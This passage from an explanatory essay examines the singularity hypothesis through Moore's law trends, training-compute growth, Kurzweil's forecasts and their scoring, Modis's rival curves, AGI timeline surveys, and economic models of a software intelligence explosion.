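| Clock speed, cycles per second | 1.4 billion | about 2 billion | 1.4 times |
| 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 7.2 times |
| Power | 400 watts | 1,000 watts | 2.5 times |
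| Operations per joule | 0.8 trillion | 2.3 trillion | 2.9 times |

Half the doublings in transistor count came from using nearly twice as much silicon, so density doubled only once in five years. Performance rose faster than transistor count or density, mainly because Nvidia devoted more of the chip to the multiplications that neural networks need. Similar gains are possible without extra transistors. Mollick cites Intel's 486 processor, whose speed rose from 20 million instructions a second in 1989 to 41 million in 1991 with the same number of transistors.

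Cost per transistor is the trend closest to Moore's original concern, and experts disagree about whether it is still falling. In 2023 the Google engineer Milind Shah presented figures indicating that it had stopped falling around 2012. Between those years, Intel insisted that its own costs were still coming down. If Shah is right, the economic trend Moore described in 1965 ended more than a decade ago. Manufacturers could still build a chip with twice as many transistors, but it would cost them about twice as much.

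Growth in computing per dollar has held up better, because buyers pay for performance rather than the number of transistors. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) found that computing per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021 for graphics processors, which run most AI. According to Fortune (2024), companies "went around Moore's law" with better software and with chips designed for particular jobs such as AI. Some of these gains are hard to repeat. AI chips have become faster partly by using 16, then 8, then 4 bits per number instead of 32, and no format can use less than one bit.

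Whether Moore's law is over therefore depends on which trend one means. Brooks declares it over after fifty years, whereas the number of transistors on a leading chip was still on schedule in 2026. Moore himself said in 2005 that the trend could not last indefinitely because of "the nature of exponentials", according to Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010). Two years later he expected a fundamental limit within 10 to 15 years, although Fortune (2007) also reports his view that barriers that look impossible tend to disappear as engineers get closer.

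Transistors cannot get much smaller. *Against the singularity hypothesis* puts the diameter of the smallest ones at about ten atoms, and three more halvings would shrink that to about one atom. Each halving quadruples the number of transistors that fit on a flat surface, so that number can double at most six or seven more times. Engineers can also stack transistors in layers, but each layer costs money and adds heat.

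### Better chips and bigger budgets

The computing that companies use to train AI has grown much faster than any of these trends. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), of the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the amount used for the largest models had risen four- to fivefold every year since 2010. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ operations. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ for its 2025 model Grok 4, about 1,600 times as many. Five years of Moore's law would multiply the number of transistors on a chip by less than six.

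Most of the difference comes from higher spending. A 4.5-fold annual rise is about 2.2 doublings a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which accounts for about 1.3 of those doublings. Chips that do more computation per dollar account for about 0.4. The rest comes from things like simpler number formats and keeping the chips busier. The studies cover different periods, so the split is approximate, but better chips clearly contribute less than higher spending.

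Physics and engineering limit progress in chips, while spending depends on what investors will pay. If spending grows 2.4-fold a year, the cost of a training run rises from $100 million to $8 billion in five years. Spending cannot keep growing at that rate for decades, because it would eventually exceed the whole economy. If budgets levelled off, the computing used in training would keep growing, but far more slowly. A forecaster who extends the recent growth in training compute is therefore predicting investors' behaviour as well as technical progress.

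### From chips to intelligence

One early forecast allows a fairly direct test of whether intelligence follows hardware. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that hardware able to support roughly human-level performance would be available by 2010, as Vinge recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008). In the same issue, the science writer John Horgan estimates that the brain performs 10 quadrillion operations a second and says supercomputers could pass that figure within a decade. Japan's K computer passed it in 2011. Five of the Blackwell chips in the table can together pass it now, though with less precise arithmetic. The hardware arrived roughly on time, but in 2011 no computer came close to a person's general abilities.

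The estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain may have been too low. The neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that brains may also compute at levels above and below the single neuron, which could raise the requirement by many orders of magnitude. The K computer also had nothing like a modern AI program to run. Walsh, adapting an example from Vinge, argues that speed alone is not enough, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

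Walsh accepts that faster computers have helped AI a great deal, and the history of neural networks shows how. Researchers knew the basic method for training them in the 1980s, but the networks they could train were too small to be very useful. Walsh quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that neural networks had not been breaking records in speech recognition because "they were not big enough". In 2012 a network trained for less than a week on two video-game graphics cards won a major contest to recognise objects in photographs.

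Moore had described something similar in the 1997 interview. He agreed that understanding speech was "more of a software problem", but said powerful hardware gave programmers a chance to solve it in other ways. He bet that people would be able to converse with their computers probably within 20 years and certainly within 50. ChatGPT appeared 25 years later, using a different solution that more computing had made practical, although computing alone had not solved the problem.

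Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that ten times as much computing lowered a language model's prediction error by about 11 per cent, which implies about 3.4 per cent for each doubling. Small improvements in prediction can make a large difference to what a model can do. In OpenAI's tests, the full version of GPT-3 reliably added two-digit numbers, whereas a version about a thirteenth of the size did so only half the time.

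The number of transistors in a machine does not measure how capable it is. A Blackwell chip has 208 billion transistors whether it is running a strong language model, a weak one or a spreadsheet. A storage module that Samsung introduced for phones in 2019 has about 2 trillion, nearly ten times as many, but it only stores data. Training can turn a useless neural network into a capable one without adding any transistors.

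Thorstad also argues that if intelligence rises more slowly than computing power, exponential growth in intelligence requires computing power to grow faster than exponentially, which Moore's law has never done. Even if intelligence doubled every two years along with transistor counts, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years. That would transform the world, but it is much slower than the explosion many supporters describe, so they need another mechanism, such as machines that improve their own design.

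Moore told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that he was "a skeptic" about the singularity and that nothing of the kind was likely for a long time. He admitted that he did not know why he felt that way, but then offered a reason unrelated to transistors. Humans have fingers and bodies as well as intellects, and he could not see how machines would match that whole combination. He applied this even to machines "intellectually more capable than humans", so his doubt does not rule out superintelligence.

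## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and his dates of 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil expects AI to match human beings by 2029 and people to merge with far more powerful machines by 2045. He bases both dates on the law of accelerating returns, his claim that technology as a whole advances exponentially because each technology helps to build the next. He treats Moore's law as one example of this, so he doesn't think the end of Moore's law would stop the exponential advance. He set out the argument in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

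### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil agrees with his critics that no single technology improves exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, which levels off once engineers have exhausted most of the method's potential. But by then people are looking for a replacement, which starts a new S-curve from a higher level. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published by Edge, he says that this succession turns a series of S-curves into one continuing exponential.

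Kurzweil's main example is the computing speed that $1,000 buys. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found five technologies in succession: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the only one that Moore's law covers. The time this speed took to double fell from three years before 1950 to about one year in the 1990s.

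A chain of S-curves does not have to be exponential, though. Suppose a new technology takes over every ten years. If each has ten times the ceiling of the one before, the chain grows tenfold a decade. If each ceiling is only 10 units higher than the last, the chain follows a straight line. If each technology raises the ceiling by half as much as the one before, the chain levels off.

Kurzweil has a model that explains why the ceilings should multiply. *V* is the computing power that a dollar buys, and *W* is what designers know about building computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, *V = aW*, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, *dW/dt = bV*. Together these give *dW/dt = abW*, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself keeps rising, which he calls double exponential growth.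 (The solution he prints is not quite that, since it simplifies to an exponential in *t²*, but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

The second assumption is the doubtful one. It means a computer ten times as powerful produces ten times as much new knowledge, however much designers already know. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that doubling chip density has taken more and more research since the early 1970s. If that is generally true, knowledge grows more slowly than the model predicts, unless spending rises fast enough to compensate.

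### From computing per dollar to two dates

To predict when AI would reach human level, Kurzweil first estimated how much computing a brain does. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second. From his curve, he projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023.

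Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware alone was not enough, so he needed a second trend for the software. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and he expected researchers to have effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He predicted that computers would then pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that judges who converse with a machine and with people could not tell them apart. He has since made a stronger prediction for 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by then an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", which would include physical tasks that a written conversation test doesn't measure.

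Kurzweil arrives at 2045 by extending the same curve and assuming that human brains stay as they are. He calculated that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, about as many as all human brains perform together. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, the machines built in one year would be a billion times as powerful as humanity. Tiny robots in the capillaries of the brain would connect people to this computing power, which is why he speaks of a merger. The 2024 book describes the same event more modestly, as people gaining millions of times their biological computing power.

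Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on the threshold he chose for the singularity. By his figures, machines would match all human brains combined in the early 2030s. He chose the later date, when machines would exceed them by a factor of a billion, because he did not think matching them would transform human life profoundly enough.

### Computing per dollar since the forecast

Kurzweil's formula implies that $1,000 should have bought about 50 quadrillion calculations a second in 2025. That January, Nvidia launched a $2,000 graphics card, the RTX 5090, which performs at most about 0.4 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. This is 0.2 quadrillion per $1,000, roughly 1/240 of the forecast. Even with 4-bit numbers, which are far less precise, the card falls short by a factor of about 60.

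The forecast failed because the doubling time stopped shrinking. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimate that it was about two and a half years, not one year or less. Kurzweil can still say that the hardware for a brain arrived on time if the brain needs less computing than he assumed. In 2005 he mentioned estimates as low as 100 trillion calculations a second, which $1,000 now buys. His date would then be right, but the curve he used to predict it would still be wrong.

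The shift Kurzweil expected to a new computing technology has not happened either. He wrote that Moore's law would end no later than 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, would take over. In 2026, transistor counts still follow Moore's law and leading AI chips are still made of silicon. He could count graphics processors as the new technology, but if he can decide afterwards what counts, the law of accelerating returns becomes very hard to refute.

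Some other trends did follow the pattern Kurzweil described. He recalls that biochemists in 1990 had spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome and thought the rest would take a century. A quantity that doubles every year grows ten-thousandfold in a little over 13 years, and the genome project finished in about that time.

### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil also argues that acceleration is much older than computers. His best-known chart plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is ten times the last. The points fall roughly on a straight line, from the two billion years between the first life and complex cells to the 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

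An obvious objection is that people remember recent events better and divide them more finely. Kurzweil's chart puts printing and the experimental method at one point, although well over a century separates them, but gives the computer and the personal computer, about thirty years apart, a point each. If he had treated both pairs alike, the recent gaps would be longer or the older ones shorter.

Kurzweil replies that the line does not depend on his choices, because fifteen lists of key events, from sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same trend. Combining lists removes the quirks of any one author, but it cannot remove a bias that all the authors share, and they were all looking back from roughly the same time. The lists are also not fully independent, since two of them are by the same person, the physicist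 Theodore Modis.

Measuring each milestone's age from the present causes a further problem. Modis merged the lists into 28 milestones. If the first happened 10 billion years ago and each later one is half as old as the one before, the last happened about 75 years ago, which is close to what the chart shows. The gap after each milestone is then about half its age. This is hyperbolic growth, and the gaps always shrink to nothing at the date the chart is drawn. Someone who drew the same kind of chart in 1900 and chose events in the same way would have found the gaps vanishing in 1900. Kevin Kelly makes a similar complaint in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, where he calls the singularity an illusion that will always seem about to happen.

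*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* fits a hyperbola to such milestones without fixing the end date in advance and gets a singularity around 2027, very close to von Foerster's date. But it concludes, contrary to Kurzweil, that there is no reason to expect an enormous acceleration around then. Some of the long-run acceleration is surely real. Our ancestors made much the same stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years, and remembering that period better would not reveal inventions at the modern rate. But a forecast depends on how fast change is speeding up now, and the chart is weak evidence of that.

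### Modis's rival curve

Modis used these milestones to argue against a singularity. He assumed that they were all equally important, so that a shorter gap between them meant faster change, and found that a logistic curve fitted better than an exponential. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports that his curve puts the peak in the rate of change around 1990, which would mean that people born after the Second World War have lived through the fastest change there will ever be.

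In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) says that the exponential curve predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none appeared, whereas the logistic curve predicted the next one around 2033. Modis (2012) had already pointed out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the exponential curve implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. Nothing like that happened, which is good evidence that the chart's acceleration has not continued.

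Modis's own curve has not predicted very well either. He has since counted AI as a milestone comparable to the internet, and he now expects the next around 2050. If we date the AI milestone to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it came after all three exponential dates but eleven years before the logistic one. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as a milestone, and there is no agreed test. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) admits that BBC television, when considering a programme on the subject, found even his own publications "too speculative".

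Forecasts with numbers are easier to check. Modis argued in 2012 that the number of transistors on a chip would grow less than eightfold from then on. The Intel processor he cited had 3.1 billion, which implies a ceiling of about 25 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell has 104 billion on each of its two pieces of silicon. He also expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013. It averaged about 2.5 per cent a year from 2014 to 2024, up from 1.9 per cent in the previous eleven years, which included a severe recession. He predicted that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off temporarily at 33 per cent within ten years. By 2022 about two-thirds of the world's people were online.

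Modis (2011) makes a better argument about the chain itself in *There Will Be No Singularity*. He accepts that new S-curves follow old ones but says that periods of slow growth come in between. American oil, one of his own examples, supports both him and Kurzweil. Production peaked in 1970 and fell by almost half by 2008. Fracking then reversed the decline, and by 2018 output had passed the old record. A new technology started a new curve, but only after 38 years of mostly falling output. A forecaster who relies on the chain to reach a date has to assume that no such gap will come before it.

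### Inventions per person and one grandmother

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, tried to measure innovation directly. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took about 7,200 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873 and by 2005 had fallen to about seven events a year per billion people, the same as in 1600.

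Kurzweil answered in *New Scientist* that the list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the lists behind his own chart. Huebner's result also means less than it seems to, because the world had about twelve times as many people in 2005 as in 1600. An equal rate per person therefore means about twelve times as many inventions a year, and any number of people can use the same invention. Huebner's figures still count against the claim that innovation feeds on itself, because each person has better tools than in 1873 yet seems to produce fewer important inventions.

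Nordmann makes a similar point without statistics by comparing his own life with his grandmother's. He also objects to applying Moore's law to medicine, which he calls extrapolating an extrapolation. Quicker blood tests, for example, do not help doctors decide what to do with the results. One reader replied that he had the same impression of his own lifetime until he listed what had changed since about 1957, including cash machines, body scanners, container shipping and mobile phones. Another objected that the comparison depends on which inventions one selects. Both are right that the comparison is a weak measure of progress, but it is a useful reminder that progress in computing does not mean progress in everything.

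### Paul Allen and the complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that faster hardware was not enough, because human-level software would require a scientific understanding of how the mind works, and such understanding does not grow exponentially. In what they called the complexity brake, the brain turns out to be more complicated the more researchers learn about it, so each advance takes more specialised knowledge than the last. They also said that Kurzweil's law was not a physical law and could stop holding.

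Kurzweil replied a week later in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He compared his law to the gas laws, which are very reliable even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. The analogy is weak because physicists can derive a gas's behaviour from the motion of its molecules, but nobody has derived the rate of invention from the behaviour of inventors.

Kurzweil had better evidence about software. He cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution about 1,000 times and better algorithms about 43,000 times, for a combined gain of about 43 million times. He also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen thought, because its design has to fit in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. But short instructions can produce something very hard to understand,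 and a brain also learns much that is not in its genes.

Researchers did not finish mapping the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, until 2024, and they are nowhere near a working model of the human brain, as Allen expected. But the strongest AI systems learned from huge amounts of text and did not need such a model. Allen was wrong to treat an understanding of the mind as a precondition for capable AI, and Kurzweil was wrong about where the software would come from.

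### Kurzweil's forecasting record

Kurzweil has made many forecasts with specific dates. In one of the best known, from 1990, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the years 2009 and 2019 in detail, so a wider range of his predictions can be checked.

Kurzweil graded his forecasts for 2009 himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Of 147, he called 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. By his grading, 86 per cent were entirely or essentially correct.

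*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats the same book as one of five case studies. Stuart Armstrong had divided the book's chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them in random order. In about 43 per cent of their 531 judgements, the volunteers rated the statement true or weakly true, and in another 43 per cent they rated it false or weakly false. One clearly wrong prediction was that most text would be dictated to a computer.

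Differences in method may explain much of the gap between 86 and 43 per cent. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that Kurzweil and Armstrong split the text into predictions differently and may disagree about whether "X is Y" means always, usually or at least once. Some sentences are too vague to grade. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the call for volunteers for the next round, gives the example of a prediction that a growing share of most jobs would be "concerned with the employee's own learning". IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* had already complained that his forecasts were hard to score. Even so, people with no stake in the result are better judges than the forecaster.

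Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements of them. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

| Verdict on the 2019 forecasts | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

The volunteers unanimously judged five statements false, all about virtual reality, including one that predicted a "fully convincing" sense of touch. The two statements they rated most accurate were that a human underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a political problem despite strong encryption. These are good forecasts, but they don't depend on accelerating technology.

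These scores have limits. The volunteers came from a single online forum, and several of the failures repeat one mistake about virtual reality. A forecast that comes true a few years late also counts as false. Nobody graded comparable forecasts that other people made in 1999, and Armstrong suspects that most would have done much worse. Still, the drop in scores between 2009 and 2019 is what we would expect if Kurzweil had overestimated the rate of progress, because that error grows with time. But distant forecasts are also harder for everyone.

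Kurzweil's predictions can be too early and still be closer than those of a more cautious expert. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil expected them in five to ten. American regulators approved semaglutide for obesity in 2021. It works mainly by reducing appetite, so it doesn't quite fit either prediction, but Kurzweil was closer on timing.

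### How 2029 compares with other forecasts

Kurzweil's 2029 date looked extreme for a long time. Everitt and colleagues list surveys in which researchers' median dates for human-level AI ranged from the 2040s to 2061. Most newer forecasts give earlier dates, but they define the event in very different ways.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, hosts questions on when two kinds of general AI will arrive. Its list of AGI questions (July 2026) showed forecasts of August 2028 for the weaker kind and October 2032 for the stronger. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and people with strong forecasting records in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The research group AI Impacts last surveyed a large sample of AI researchers in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers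 of 2,778 of them.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | A computer passes a demanding Turing test | 2029 |
| Metaculus, weaker | One system passes a conversation test, does well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learns an old video game | 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger | One system passes a two-hour test with text, images and sound, assembles a model car, and does well on knowledge and programming tests | 2032 |
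| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (strong forecasters) |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80 per cent chance. The experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 per cent. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

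AI Impacts' figure of 2047 is nearly three years old, and it is 13 years earlier than the answer to the same question in 2022. It also depends heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which is nearly the same question, the median answer was 2116.

Kurzweil's date therefore fits well with forecasts of a machine that passes tests, but is about two decades earlier than forecasts of one that outperforms professionals at everything. His own test falls between the two. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, with judges who interview each candidate for two hours. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) found that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes.

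### How a wrong law can give a right date

If a computer wins the bet in 2029, Kurzweil would deserve credit for an impressive forecast, made in 2002. But the win would not confirm the law of accelerating returns, because two of the trends he based the forecast on have already failed. Computing per dollar is far below his curve, and companies made up for the shortfall by spending vastly more on each system. Nobody has copied the brain's software, and researchers trained networks on text instead.

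A small example is Kurzweil's prediction that most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. They did not, but the forecast came close to true for many office workers in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which had nothing to do with his reasons.

The date of 2045 depends on these reasons. Higher spending can bring AI forward by some years, but spending can't keep growing several times faster than the economy until the 2040s. If computing per dollar goes on doubling every two and a half years, $1,000 will buy about 50 quadrillion operations a second in 2045. That is about one two-billionth of Kurzweil's forecast, which would not be reached until about 2120. Reaching it by 2045 would require the doubling time to fall to about six months and stay there for twenty years. Kurzweil expects that acceleration to come from machines that redesign themselves.

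## The argument that machines will improve themselves ever faster

Many supporters of the singularity think that machines able to redesign themselves would be enough to cause one, whatever happens to Moore's law or Kurzweil's curves. They need to assume only that a machine can do AI research and that the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next.

### Good, Vinge and Chalmers

I. J. Good set out the argument in a few sentences of his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it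 more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument does not depend on the date.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this window largely on the trend in computer hardware, so it is open to the same doubts as Kurzweil's dates. It closes in about four years. He also doubted that anyone could prevent this. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

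Competition is a reason to expect that people will build such machines if they can, but it does not show that they can. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government would block such research, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power might then build the machines first. But competition does not always lead people to develop a technology. Nobody has credibly reported cloning a human being in the thirty years since the sheep Dolly was born, although cloning offers a country far less than AI would.

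Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, turned Good's argument into numbered premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is such AI, then within decades there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, then within decades there will be superintelligence.
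4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence.

Each step of Chalmers's argument holds only if nothing stops intelligent beings from using their abilities to create others. He lists disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention as possible obstacles, and he thinks the last two are the most likely. He uses "superintelligence" to mean an intelligence at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse.

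In support of human-level AI, he argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

The step beyond human level depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve the process to get more intelligent children. Machine learning looks more promising, because engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer.

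The step to superintelligence depends on the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence always yields a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundred generations multiply intelligence almost 14,000 times. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Good's reasoning shows only that each machine could build a better one, not how much better, so it is compatible with both outcomes. Chalmers thought denying proportionality was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 contributions to a symposium on his paper had concentrated on it.

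### How strong the feedback has to be

Chalmers's premises leave open how quickly the generations follow each other. An equation that economists use for research can fill this gap:

*A′/A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)*

*A* is AI ability, *A′/A* is its growth rate, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but it is lower if some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further progress becomes as AI improves.

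As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, better AI means more research effort. If *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the equation becomes *A′/A = c × A^(λ−β)*. This is the same kind of feedback that Kremer proposed between population and ideas, with AI systems in place of people.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. When *A* doubles, the extra research effort speeds up progress by a factor of 1.62, and the greater difficulty slows it by a factor of 1.41. The growth rate rises by about 15 per cent, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. Doubling times shorten if λ is greater than β and lengthen if it is smaller. In the table, the first doubling always takes a year.

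| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total | Twenty doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 20 years | 101 years |

In the top row, *A* becomes infinite after 7.7 years. As with von Foerster's equation, this only means that the formula must stop applying before then. But the first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take less than six years.

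An older version of the argument relies on much stronger feedback. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience time. Once the designers are computers, the next doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to four years. This amounts to setting λ − β at 1, so that each doubling takes half as long as the last. Yudkowsky no longer endorses the estimate.

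Growth in the bottom row can still be dramatic. If automated researchers cut the first doubling from a year to a month, ten doublings take 20 months, even though each is slower than the one before. People living through this might well call it an explosion. Growth can jump to a much higher rate without accelerating afterwards, and the condition on λ and β determines only whether it accelerates.

### Estimates for AI software

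In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) apply this model to software, which here includes network designs, training methods and data. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*, as the equation assumes. Their scenario begins when AI can handle every part of AI research, from choosing questions to training the next system. They expect that companies will soon afterwards be able to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

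Their key quantity is *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. In the equation, *r* is λ divided by β, and doubling times shrink if *r* is above 1. If software improves at a steady rate, past growth rates are enough to calculate *r* without measuring λ or β, because the added research effort must be just offsetting the rising difficulty. For example, if software efficiency doubles every year and research effort every two years, *r* is 2.

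According to Forethought, which published the report, software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so *r* is probably above 1. Davidson's median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. He spreads the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, which implies a chance of slightly under 60 per cent that *r* is above 1.

A value of 1.2 would also give only weak acceleration. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, so ten doublings take 7.5 times as long as the first, compared with ten times as long without acceleration.

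These estimates depend heavily on the choice of data. Davidson derived an *r* of about 3 from Epoch AI's finding that the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled every nine months. OpenAI's estimate of 16 months for the same task lowers *r* to about 1.7. Davidson considers OpenAI's method more relevant because it measures the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Some of the faster progress Epoch found may have come from methods that only work on bigger computers, and in a software explosion the computers would stay the same size.

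*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) all put substantial probability on values of *r* above 1. But it considers the data weak and the models misspecified, and recommends targeted experiments instead of more curve fitting. For instance, the number of researchers is a crude measure of effort, because those researchers also had more and more computing power. If that computing power contributed to past progress, *r* will be lower when computing power is fixed.

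*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up to the 2025 report, gives odds of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. The follow-up and the original report draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence. A reader of the follow-up on the forum LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The odds are best read as informed opinion, though they rule out treating an explosion as either certain or absurd.

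### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claim that it will then keep growing faster. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so handing the work to machines does not remove it.

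This is a good reason to think that β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Chips are a useful example because Thorstad relies on them. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which makes *r* about 5. Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, but progress would still have accelerated if the supply of designers and factories had grown in proportion to the improvement in chips.

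Readers raised a similar point under Harris's summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. One cited economic models that produce hyperbolic growth despite strongly diminishing returns. Someone defending Thorstad replied that he never called diminishing returns decisive, but asks supporters for evidence strong enough to overcome them. That is fair, since he treats the singularity as an extraordinary claim and puts the burden of proof on its supporters. Returns may also diminish more steeply as a field matures, so an *r* above 1 today could fall below 1 after several doublings. In that case, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would prevent an explosion rather than only slow it down.

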